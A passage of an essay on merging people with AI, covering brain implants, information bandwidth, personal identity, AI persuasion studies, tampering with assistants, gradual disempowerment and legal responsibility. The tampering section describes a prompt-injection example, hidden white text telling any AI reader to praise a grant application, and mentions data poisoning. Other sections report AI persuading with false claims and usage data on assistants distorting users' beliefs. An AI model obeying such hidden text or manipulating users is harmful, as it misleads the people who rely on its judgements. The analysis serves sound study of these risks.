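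Researchers are also trying to restore the sound of a voice. Johnson reports in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that a team at the University of California, Davis, turned one man's brain signals directly into speech with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sang a scale. Reanalysis of the recordings raised the share of intelligible words to 94 per cent, but outside experts want to see tests in real time.

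Other companies hope to avoid open brain surgery. Synchron, which has raised $145 million, according to Stay Tuned with Preet Bharara, delivers its device through a blood vessel. Subsense, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined in September, wants people to inhale nanoparticles. Kurzweil told an audience that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, Fortune (2026) reports. Altman's company, Merge Labs, was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief, but that valuation is evidence of investors' hopes and not of what the technology can do.

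### Restored function and added intelligence

These implants have changed people's lives. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, used to operate a computer with a stick held in his mouth. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it, and has gone back to university to study neuroscience, though he still has to learn it as other students do. None of these trials has shown that an implant makes anyone remember, reason or plan better than before their illness or injury.

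Cursor control comes closest to an exception. Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse transmit 8 to 10 bits a second on average, and that several participants with implants have reached this range. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports a newer claim of 11.32 bits a second. If that is right, an implant can slightly outperform a typical hand with a mouse. Faster cursor control could make someone very good at computer games, but it would not help them judge which of two charities deserves a grant.

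In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh that shares its title with Altman's post, Vance writes of AI being fused right into Arbaugh's brain. This describes Silicon Valley's hopes better than it describes the device. The implant records electrical signals, and software uses them to work out where Arbaugh wants the cursor to go. The implant doesn't put facts into his head. Neuralink's engineers have also built a way for a participant to call up Grok, Musk's AI system, by thinking "Hey Neuralink". This helps someone who can't speak or type, but the officer can already open her assistant with one finger.

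The summary of Phoenix's talk mentions implants with a million connections, which might let people learn a language in an afternoon. Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. More electrodes would record more of the brain's activity, but teaching someone a language would mean changing the brain, and nobody yet knows which of the trillions of connections between neurons to change.

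### Would a faster link make people think faster?

Musk's hopes depend largely on bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries each second. In October 2026, he predicted that within a few years Neuralink's output would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing. Tesla Mag notes that the company has published no date or figure to support this. The argument is that people and computers can't work together at full speed while people have to speak or type.

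Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess many letters from the ones before them. At five characters a word, *w* words a minute is therefore 5*w*/60, or *w*/12, bits a second.

| Means of communication | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
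|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6 |
| Speech implant used at home for two years | 56 | 5 |
| Neuralink typing by imagined finger movements, fastest | 40 | 3 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Typing implant described by Brown University, fastest | 22 | 2 |

The table ignores errors, so the implants' real rates are a little lower. The cursor figures can't be compared with the table's because they measure how fast someone can select targets, whether or not the selections mean anything. At 11.32 bits a second, a person choosing letters from 30 equally likely keys would use 4.9 bits per letter and type about 28 words a minute, or roughly 2 bits a second of English.

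The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that they averaged the rates of activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye alone account for that, since there are about 6 million of them and each can transmit about 270 bits a second.

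If Zheng and Meister are right, the main limit on how fast people can communicate is the brain, rather than the mouth or thumbs. Someone memorising a row of digits is hardly moving, but still takes them in at a similarly slow rate. Speech already carries about as much information as their estimate allows, so most of the capacity of a faster connection would go unused. Paradromics says its implant has reached more than 200 bits a second in the company's own benchmark tests. That figure measures how fast the device can collect information from neurons, and doesn't show that anyone could express themselves 20 times as fast.

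Suppose the officer needs 20 minutes to decide what to tell a disappointed applicant, and her letter is 300 words long. Typing at 40 words a minute takes her 7.5 minutes, and dictating at 160 takes just under 2. An implant that sent 1,600 words a minute would take 11 seconds. The whole job would take 27.5 minutes with typing, about 22 with dictation and about 20 with the implant, so dictation would provide most of the saving.

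A faster link would help more when a person knows what she wants but words convey it poorly. An architect might be able to send the shape of a roof she is picturing, and a surgeon might guide a robotic hand more precisely. A link from the machine to the brain might one day deliver information faster than reading. But the officer would still have to understand a report before she could judge it, and Zheng and Meister's estimate covers understanding as well as speaking.

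In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that this estimate neglects the fast processing that controls the body. Someone walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it, and a count of words or digits captures little of this. A future implant might be able to use such signals.

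The count also depends on what researchers treat as information. A written transcript leaves out tone, timing and facial expression, which is partly why the Davis team wants to restore pitch as well as words. A low rate of behaviour also doesn't show that little is happening inside the brain. A mathematician may think hard for a month and then write one line. These objections make the figure of 10 bits a doubtful measure of all that a brain does. They help Musk's argument less, because people would need to make deliberate choices and give explanations to direct an AI system, and the slow rates appear in those activities.

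People don't always need much bandwidth to control something. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 options, and a single bit is enough to tell an agent to stop. The officer can approve the fund's entire budget by saying yes, but she has difficulty knowing whether she should. An implant that transmits her approval faster doesn't help her decide.

### Would the person survive?

Present implants leave people's brains almost entirely as they were, and nobody doubts that Arbaugh is the same man he was before surgery. Full merging could be different. In *Could You Merge with AI?* (2020), the philosophers Cody Turner and Susan Schneider argue that even medically safe radical enhancement might end the life of the person who sought it, leaving a brilliant being who had that person's name but was someone else.

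Schneider has illustrated the worry with a device from a science-fiction story by Greg Egan. A computer called the jewel sits in someone's head from birth and learns to imitate her brain. Once it does so perfectly, surgeons remove the brain and the jewel takes over. Her friends notice no difference. But before the operation she had both a brain and a jewel that imitated it, so it seems natural to say that the original has been thrown away.

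Gradual replacement is harder to judge. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of the grants officer's brain every month with electronic parts that do the same work. She goes back to her desk after each operation, and nobody can point to a month in which she disappeared. After 100 months, none of her original brain is left.

Many philosophers would say she has survived. On the psychological continuity view, which goes back to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if memories, intentions and character link the two in the right way. The links can form an overlapping chain. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 5, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being 5. The officer's operations would leave such a chain intact, as ordinary ageing does.

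One objection is that psychological patterns can be copied. Surgeons could build two electronic brains with the officer's pattern, and each would remember being her. If the right pattern were enough for survival, both would be her, which is impossible because they are two people and she was one. Defenders of the continuity view can add a rule that a person survives only if there is no rival copy. But it is strange for her survival to depend on whether somebody has built another brain elsewhere.

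Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to them, rather than about identity itself. Both copies would have those connections to the officer, so on his view she should not fear the operations as she would fear death, even if nobody afterwards is strictly identical to her.

Parfit's answer is less reassuring if merging changes people a great deal, as its supporters intend. Suppose the officer keeps 99 per cent of her memories and traits from each month to the next. After 100 months she has about 37 per cent of those she started with, and after 300 months, or 25 years, about 5 per cent. Each stage is closely connected to the one before, but the person at the end may care about nothing that the officer cared about. People also change over 25 years without surgery, so this alone doesn't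 show that she has died, but it gives her less reason to look forward to the result as her own future.

The new parts might also fail to support consciousness. The officer could then keep talking and working normally while her experiences slowly vanished. David Chalmers argued in a 1995 paper that this is implausible because, halfway through, she would be thinking normally yet be completely wrong about her own experience. She would sincerely say she saw a bright red while experiencing a dull one. Functionalists will accept this reply, but anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue has less reason to. Her behavior can't settle the matter, because both sides expect it to be the same.

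Eric Olson and other animalists hold that each of us is a living organism and that our survival doesn't depend on our psychology. On this view, an animal survives getting an artificial hip, but it ceases to exist if machinery replaces all its living parts, even if the resulting machine has its memories.

Extended cognition suggests a safer kind of merger, in which people add parts and keep their brains. If Otto's notebook is part of Otto, he gained it without losing anything. The difficulty returns if the added part gradually takes over nearly all the thinking and then the brain dies. If Otto died, his family would hardly think he had survived in his notebook. A system that could speak and plan as he had would be a harder case, though his family might still think he had died.

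### What would count as humanity surviving?

In a hypothetical 2200, ten billion minds run on computers. They remember human childhoods, argue about politics and put on plays. No living human beings remain. Nobody died violently, and everyone chose to be replaced over several generations. Whether humanity has survived depends on whether the word refers only to living human beings or also to these minds.

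If humanity is a biological species, it is extinct in this scenario. If it consists of persons, and psychological continuity is enough for a person to survive, then many humans are still alive. If what matters is a tradition of values and projects, humanity may be flourishing. What counts as a catastrophe therefore depends partly on personal ontology, the study of what we fundamentally are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, so the world of 2200 could count as a great success under it. But an animalist would say that every person who underwent full replacement died, even though the authorities recorded each operation as successful.

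In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that even Altman's "good case" would mean the extinction of our species. Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of extinction that people often confuse. In terminal extinction, our species disappears for good, whether or not it has successors. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. A complete merger with AI might prevent final extinction but cause terminal extinction.

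Altman's wording gives Torres some support. In his 2017 post, he predicted that humans would design their own descendants, which no species has done before, and leaving descendants is not the same as surviving. The Nation (2026) contrasts that post with Altman's more recent statement that "we want to build tools to augment and elevate people", and not to replace them. However, Torres goes too far in saying that Altman's utopia would entail humanity's complete disappearance, because Altman counted friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, and that would leave the species intact.

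It also matters how a species ends. Everyone freely choosing to become something else would be very different from a machine killing everyone, even though the human species would go extinct in both cases. But Phoenix expects people to accept implants because they won't be able to compete without them, and someone who has to choose between a brain operation and unemployment is not choosing very freely. If people who refused implants lost their jobs, their influence and eventually their legal protection, the protection merging offered humanity would have come at their expense.

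We can compare this risk with the one that merging is supposed to remove. According to Recall's summary, Phoenix said that when he asked people who build AI whether there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity within 20 years, nearly all of them raised their hands. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that replacing a brain kills its owner, they should also think that giving everyone the procedure carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The doubt is philosophical, so if replacement killed one person for that reason, it would kill them all. Nobody would find out, because each new mind would remember the operation and say that it had gone well.

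Adding a removable implant carries much less of this risk than replacing a brain. If the officer disliked what an implant was doing to her, surgeons could take it out and she could go back to typing. But the implant would also give her less of what advocates of merging want, because she and the AI system would still be separate parties.

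## Which dangers does close integration add?

An AI system can greatly influence someone's thinking without being wired to their brain. The grants officer's assistant reads applications before she does, drafts her letters and keeps a record of her promises. If it is faulty, or someone has tampered with it, her judgement may suffer before she notices anything wrong. Most of these dangers depend only on how closely she relies on the assistant, so they would remain even if extended cognition were false. But some of the harms would be of a different kind if the assistant were part of her mind.

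### Manipulation by a system that knows its user

Manipulating someone means exploiting weaknesses in her judgement instead of giving her good reasons. An assistant is well placed to do this because it has to learn about its user to be useful. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine a system that notices a word or tone of voice someone tends to use just before a compelling argument, and suggests that she use it more often. The same knowledge could make a weak argument feel compelling. They fear that systems that monitor people to find the most effective moments to intervene could become sophisticated means of surveillance and manipulation. Such an assistant can also suggest what its user says, which a salesman who studies his customers can rarely do.

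AI systems can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for around 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Software paired them at random with a person or an AI model, without telling them which. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

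| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. This did not significantly improve their results.

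The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote more and replied faster. They answered almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

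In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.

These results are strong, but they come from AI systems that had no history with the participants and that researchers had instructed to persuade them. Changing one's mind after hearing relevant facts is reasonable, so the experiments don't show that the AI manipulated anyone, although its success with false claims is worrying. The experiments also don't show that knowing a user well makes an AI system more persuasive, since these systems were persuasive without it.

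The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but the officer uses her assistant every day. If a shift shrank that much at a steady rate over ten months, it would lose about 17 per cent of its size each month. An assistant that pushed her by one point a month could then keep her about 5 points away from the view she would otherwise hold. Real shifts may fade less evenly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

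An assistant can also influence her without arguing, as in the experiments where biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions. None of this influence requires the assistant to be part of her mind. But if it is, persuasion no longer fits the familiar picture, in which she receives an argument from outside and decides whether to accept it. Labelling AI-written messages relies on that picture, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research found no evidence that labels make them less persuasive.

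### Tampering with the assistant

If Clark and Chalmers are right, someone who altered the address in Otto's notebook would change what he believed without touching him.

An assistant can be altered in more ways than a notebook. An intruder could edit the officer's stored notes or the hidden instructions that guide the model's behavior. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, also mentions data poisoning, which means planting misleading material in a model's training data, and inputs designed to make a model misbehave. For example, an applicant could use white text on a white page of his budget to instruct any AI system that reads it to call the project outstanding. He would not need access to the charity's computers, and the officer would see only an enthusiastic summary.

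Tampering with an assistant would probably often work. When Shaw and Nave rigged their chatbot to be wrong, most people who consulted it adopted its answer. This does not show how often anyone tampers with real assistants, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold discuss the danger only in principle, without citing attacks.

Tampering is also harder to notice than theft. Otto would know if a burglar took his notebook, but an altered notebook looks much like the original. To detect a changed note, the officer would need a separate copy or a colleague who remembered the promise. She couldn't detect it by asking the assistant that holds the note, or by searching her memory for something she stopped remembering a year ago.

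Hernández-Orallo and Vold conclude that nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission. They cite the philosophers Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos, who ask whether compromising someone's computer could be a personal assault. The extended mind thesis matters here. If the officer's notes are part of her memory, an intruder who edits them has altered her mind. On the embedded view, he has damaged her property and deceived her, a different wrong that may be just as harmful. Both sides could still agree to protect a tool more strongly the more someone depends on it, without first settling where the mind ends.

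### Dependence on a company that can change the system

The company that runs an assistant can alter it more easily than an intruder can, and usually has the right to. It can replace the model, limit how much of a conversation the model takes into account, cap the number of messages, raise the price or close the service. According to Bye and Kuhlmann's *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and led to a public backlash. They also report that after China introduced rules on human-like AI services, major platforms removed their companion features and cut millions of people off from their accumulated conversations.

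Bye and Kuhlmann argue that such changes can be interventions in people's cognition. Some people, including some neurodivergent people, reason best through a long, continuing exchange. If a company breaks off that exchange, it changes the conditions under which they think. Bye and Kuhlmann appeal to cognitive liberty, which is the right to control one's own mental processes. They say that a company needs a stronger justification for intervening in a person's thinking than for altering a product.

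They maintain that this holds even if the system only supports thinking and is not part of it. That conclusion seems hasty. A council that closes a library also disrupts its readers' thinking, but we would normally call the closure a bad decision about libraries, not an interference with minds. If the assistant only supports thinking, the company owes its users something closer to what the council owes its readers, such as good reasons, fair warning and time to make other arrangements. This would still justify much of what Bye and Kuhlmann propose, including a public register of changes and a way for users to challenge them.

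Bye and Kuhlmann consider the objection that companies and regulators are simply governing a risky product under uncertainty. They reply that those who govern must still admit that they are exercising authority, state their grounds, weigh the drawbacks and let people object. They also distinguish between warning users about a product and telling them that their own account of using it is mistaken. The reply is persuasive for planned changes, such as retiring a model. It is less persuasive when a company finds that its chatbot has been confirming people's delusions, because more people could be harmed during a long consultation.

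Dependence on one company can also lead people who have never met to make the same mistakes. Suppose 300 charities use the same assistant, and a new version gives low scores to applications without numerical targets. Youth theatres across the country could lose their funding in the same month, while each officer would see only one or two odd rankings. When officers judge alone, their mistakes differ, so a theatre that one fund rejects may succeed at another. A shared fault removes this protection, whether or not the assistant is part of anyone's mind.

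### How often people hand over their judgement

Bye and Kuhlmann say that users are often uniquely placed to know whether an AI system is helping or harming their thinking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

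Those harms are hard to see in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for them. One Claude model discarded conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe. It also checked for signs that harm had happened, such as users expressing regret or acting on false beliefs.

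| Type of risk | What it involves | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms or supplies false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that should express her values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

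These rates are low, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the AI to write every message to a romantic partner and to say when to send it. Some who sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

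By contrast, most users who acted on false beliefs did not express regret and continued to believe them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. A company that trained its assistant to win approval could therefore unintentionally teach it to take over people's judgement. But the ratings could also show that some people like being told what to do.

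The study has several weaknesses, some of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Each conversation was judged separately, so a user who regretted a message the next day and never told Claude would not appear in the figures. Moderate or severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

Anthropic's own model also did the rating. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that close could still label a moderate case severe. Even a low error rate matters because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 50 of the 76 cases of severe reality distortion in every 100,000 conversations.

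Reliance is enough to explain the study's results, since a person can hand over a decision to something separate from her. The fact that the regretful users disowned the words seems to be only weak evidence against treating an assistant's drafts as part of its user's mind, because people also say "that wasn't me" about things they themselves shouted in an argument.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence over whole institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary incentives could turn this loss into an existential catastrophe through small steps, without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

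The argument starts from why institutions take notice of people. Firms need workers and customers, so a strike or a boycott costs them money. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture depends on people to write songs, report news and decide which ideas to pass on. If AI systems take over this work, institutions can run without people's cooperation, and people lose one of their main ways of steering them.

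The losses can reinforce one another. Suppose firms replace many of their workers with AI. The government collects less tax from wages and more from a few large AI companies, so it becomes reluctant to upset them. Those companies also run the systems that produce much of the news and entertainment, which present automation as normal and resistance as pointless. Voters then ask for fewer limits on automation, and firms replace more workers. This can happen even if every firm, minister and editor acts sensibly and none of them wants the result.

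*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of this danger in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities. It suggests managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. But income doesn't guarantee influence, since a government could pay everyone a generous allowance and still have little reason to listen to them.

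One objection is that people don't need to be economically useful to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that governments funded by oil are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its history suggests that if people build strong institutions first, those institutions can survive when the government no longer depends on taxpayers.

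Another difficulty is the assumption that AI will keep advancing while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds this assumption in several accounts that otherwise differ. The assumption is questionable because millions of people who had lost their jobs would probably resist. They could elect governments that restrict AI, and a serious political crisis could interrupt the investment that progress depends on. The scenario therefore requires disempowerment to be gradual or comfortable enough that people don't resist while they still can.

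The case for the scenario therefore rests mostly on an argument about incentives. Sharma and colleagues' figures come from individual conversations and do not measure whether people are losing influence over economies or governments. But the researchers suggest a link between the two. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects their members' values less well, they could displace people working without AI, and less of society's work would then reflect what people want.

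Close integration adds a danger because it can hide the loss. If an AI system replaced the grants officer, everyone would see that a person no longer made the decisions, but if she keeps her job and signs whatever the assistant recommends, the records will show a human decision every time. A better test than the records is whether the outcome would change if she disagreed, and whether she still knows enough to disagree.

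Gradual disempowerment does not require extended cognition, but careless use of the thesis could make it harder to notice. A person can lose control of part of herself, as happens with a bad habit, so even if the assistant is part of the officer's mind, it matters whether she can still correct it. Someone who reasons that she makes every decision the assistant makes, because it is part of her, could overlook her loss of control.

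### Schneider's global brain

The officer's fund is also connected to other organisations. Applicants ask their own AI systems what funds tend to support, and those systems learn from projects that have won money. The officer's assistant then learns from the resulting applications. After a few years, every youth theatre might promise "measurable confidence outcomes", even though no officer, applicant or company decided this.

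Schneider thinks loops like this could become part of a global brain, a planet-wide network of AI systems, sensors, data centres and people. She thinks today's language models already greatly exceed people in at least some respects, even if they are much worse in others. As companies connect systems like these to search engines, email and other services, one or more of the resulting networks may start to remember, predict and adapt as a whole. People connected to such a network would then become parts of it.

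Schneider calls someone using social media a dynamical node, because they send information and also receive posts chosen in response, which affect what they do next. A camera watching a beach is a simpler kind of node that only sends information. Schneider says an organisation might control a global brain, but a network could also develop goals that nobody gave it. This creates what she calls the megasystem control problem. Each company can test its own product, but nobody has the authority or the information to control how all the products behave together. She compares testing one product to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

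The claim that people and AI systems form a brain is much less certain than the claim that they influence each other in ways nobody planned. Economies also adapt, contain people in feedback loops and surprise those who study them, and they did so long before computers. Schneider says she is confident that people are already dynamical nodes but unsure whether a global brain exists. But her premise describes people as nodes *in a global brain*, so it can't be true unless one already exists. She does have good evidence that people are in feedback loops with particular services.

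She also suggests that governments may run secret networks that draw on public ones. This is plausible, but the networks' supposed secrecy can't count as evidence for them, because we would also find nothing if they didn't exist.

Her definition suggests what better evidence would look like. One sign would be that when engineers switched off one service, others with different owners compensated in ways nobody had programmed. Another would be that the network kept returning to the same state after disturbances, even when that state served no company's interests. To test whether people were working parts of the network, researchers could give a random selection of funds a different assistant and see whether applications also changed at funds that had kept the old one. If researchers could predict all of this from the companies' separate aims, the network would look more like a market than a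 brain.

Such tests would be difficult, because one app can belong to several networks at once and even specialists may not be able to tell where a network ends. Schneider also points to an OpenAI experiment in which AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned, without instruction, to stockpile objects. The experiment shows that interacting systems can surprise their designers, but a simple game is very different from a planet-wide mind. In the paper, which she finished in January 2025, she expected a global brain within five to ten years if there wasn't one already.

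Schneider says that her argument does not depend on the extended mind thesis. She doubts that using a laptop extends anyone's mind, although she thinks a well-integrated brain implant could. On her account, the laptop's user can still be a node. The danger may not require close reliance, since an applicant who has never used an AI assistant may still have to write her application to suit the one that reads it.

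## Who is responsible for what a person and an AI system do together?

A man who has just come off a long flight sees a doctor about a swollen, painful calf. She describes his symptoms to an AI assistant, which suggests a pulled muscle and recommends rest. She agrees and sends him home. But he has a blood clot, and two days later it travels to his lungs and nearly kills him. Before she had the assistant, she would probably have ordered a scan.

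If a doctor's AI assistant is a tool, responsibility is divided as it would be for a thermometer. The manufacturer is responsible if the thermometer reads two degrees too low, and the doctor is responsible for believing that reading when the patient is obviously feverish. If the assistant is an adviser, it is more like a colleague, who would share the blame for careless advice and might lose her licence. The assistant has no licence and cannot compensate the patient, so the company that made it or the hospital that bought it must bear its share of the blame, or nobody will.

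If the assistant is part of the doctor's own thinking, the error is hers, just as if she had misremembered the signs of a clot. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned in 2019 that this view could dilute the developer's responsibility. If people see the user as merely enhanced and still in control, they will probably hold her responsible, and software licences already push responsibility onto users. The two researchers also noted that where the law forbids a system to work alone, a company could get around it by employing people to use the system and attributing the results to those people. A doctor employed this way who signs 400 reports in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each.

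A manufacturer is still responsible for its product after the product becomes part of somebody. An artificial hip is part of a patient's body if anything artificial is, and its maker may still have to pay damages if it sheds metal into his blood. The maker is responsible for how it designed, tested and advertised the hip, all of which happened before the operation. In the same way, the developer of an AI assistant is responsible for how it designed, tested and advertised the assistant, even if the assistant becomes part of a user's mind.

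Blaming the doctor more does not require blaming the company less. Two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame. Compensation, however, has to be divided between the doctor and the company, because the patient should receive it only once. A court that treated the AI assistant as part of the doctor might make her insurer pay more, even though neither she nor the company had acted any differently.

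The extended view also doesn't show that she was negligent. People forget things without being at fault, although a doctor who relies on her memory for a dose that her colleagues would look up is careless. However we describe the assistant, we have to ask whether she relied on it reasonably. In the trial on kidney disease, GPT-5 alone was right about twice as often as clinicians without it, so following such a system can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. She also has a selfish reason to follow it, because she can point to the assistant if she accepts bad advice, whereas the record will show that she had the right advice if she rejects it.

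### What a person must control and understand

Someone may be so dependent on a device, or so confused by it, that we can't fairly hold her responsible at all. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for being a moral agent: a person must be able to choose freely, work out what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on her conclusion, which includes being motivated to do so. The paper considers hypothetical AI extenders that determine whether a person meets these conditions.

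One of their characters, Riku, can't read other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that interprets faces and voices lets him take people's feelings into account. Others can then fairly blame him for ignoring those feelings, so the helmet has made him responsible for more. Another character, Reko, uses an app to organise his work, his children's hobbies and his messages to friends. Eventually the app makes his choices for him, and he is no longer fully in charge of what he does. A third, Jari, buys a memory enhancer that starts to give him vivid images of events that never happened, and he bases his moral decisions on them.

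These devices are imaginary, so the cases test our judgements about responsibility, not the effects of real products. Telakivi and colleagues count the helmet as part of what makes Riku a moral agent, but they regard Reko as an agent whom technology is holding back, even though both men are closely coupled to a device. They explain this by separating the boundary of a person's thinking from the boundary of the person as an agent. They count the abilities that make someone a moral agent as part of the agent, but not whatever blocks those abilities.

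This seems to let people take credit for a device's successes and disown its failures. Jari enjoyed the memory enhancer while it worked, and it would be odd to say that it was part of him in March but not in April, when he was wearing it in the same way. But responsibility does depend on whether he could still reason from things that had really happened, and by April he could not. The Helsinki account is useful for deciding who can answer for an action, even if it is little help in deciding where Jari's mind ends.

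On this account, the doctor is still a moral agent, since one bad recommendation did not destroy her ability to think about her patient. Her honest mistake may excuse her, but we would not exempt her from judgement as we exempt a small child. Her position would be closer to Reko's if, after five years with the assistant, she could no longer tell which calves needed a scan. Even then, she might be to blame for letting herself lose that skill, as a driver who falls asleep is to blame for setting out exhausted. Telakivi and colleagues say such judgements depend partly on whether the person chose the device and knew its risks. A doctor whose hospital requires her to use the assistant has not really chosen it.

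Telakivi and colleagues require control, but they don't specify how well a person must understand her device. A stricter view is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a process they can't inspect. The doctor couldn't see why the assistant rated a pulled muscle as more likely than a clot, and its engineers might not have been able to tell her.

That view would excuse too much, because the doctor can't inspect her own brain either. Experienced doctors often sense that a patient is seriously ill before they can say why, and we still hold them responsible for what they do about it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that people use pens and keyboards well without anyone explaining how they work. The doctor needs to know when the assistant tends to fail, and she needs a practical way to check or overrule it.

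But she may not have this knowledge. She has had decades to learn when her memory is unreliable, and her teachers, who had the same kind of brain, could warn her about common mistakes. She may have used the assistant for only six months, during which the company replaced the model twice. The company has the test results and hears from other hospitals, so perhaps it could have known that the assistant was bad at spotting clots even if she couldn't.

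### What a company knows through its AI systems

Suppose 40 hospitals had complained that the assistant missed blood clots, but no manager had read more than one or two of the complaints, which were scattered among two million emails. Whether the company has to pay could depend on whether it knew about the problem. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) explains that courts have traditionally treated a company as knowing what its people know. Some courts count only what the people who direct the company know, while others combine what different employees know.

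Perrier proposes to measure instead what the company could find out with its people and systems together. Each method of establishing a fact gets a score:

s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the time the method is expected to take, τ is a reference time, and ε is the chance of an error. If the errors are independent, 1 − ε is the product of the chances that the method finds the right material, that it states the material correctly, and that the final check works. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

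In our example, an AI search takes six minutes. Its three stages succeed 95, 96 and 98 per cent of the time, so the whole search is about 89 per cent reliable. Archivists would need 160 hours but would be 99 per cent reliable.

| Method | Score if τ is one hour | Score if τ is one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Archivists | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| AI search | 0.81 | 0.13 |

With a threshold of 0.75 and a reference time of one hour, the company did not know about the complaints until it had the AI search. With a reference time of one minute, it never knew. The verdict therefore depends on the reference time, which the formula doesn't set and the court would have to choose. The formula also undervalues slow but certain methods. A contract that takes a day to fetch from a vault scores at most 0.04 with a reference time of one hour, but few judges would let a company deny knowing what it had signed.

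The score is the same whether or not anyone ran the search, so it is a better measure of what a company ought to have known than of what it actually knew. Perrier also applies it, persuasively, to wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding knowledge). A company that could have found 40 complaints in six minutes and chose not to look has a poor excuse. However, a rule based only on the tools a company owns would reward it for not buying good ones, so a court would also have to ask what a careful company would have bought.

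Perrier bases this proposal on extended cognition and treats databases and language models as parts of a corporate mind. A judge could use the measure without accepting either idea. For example, a company that sells medical software should read the complaints it receives whether or not its servers think.

### Whether damaging a device can be assault

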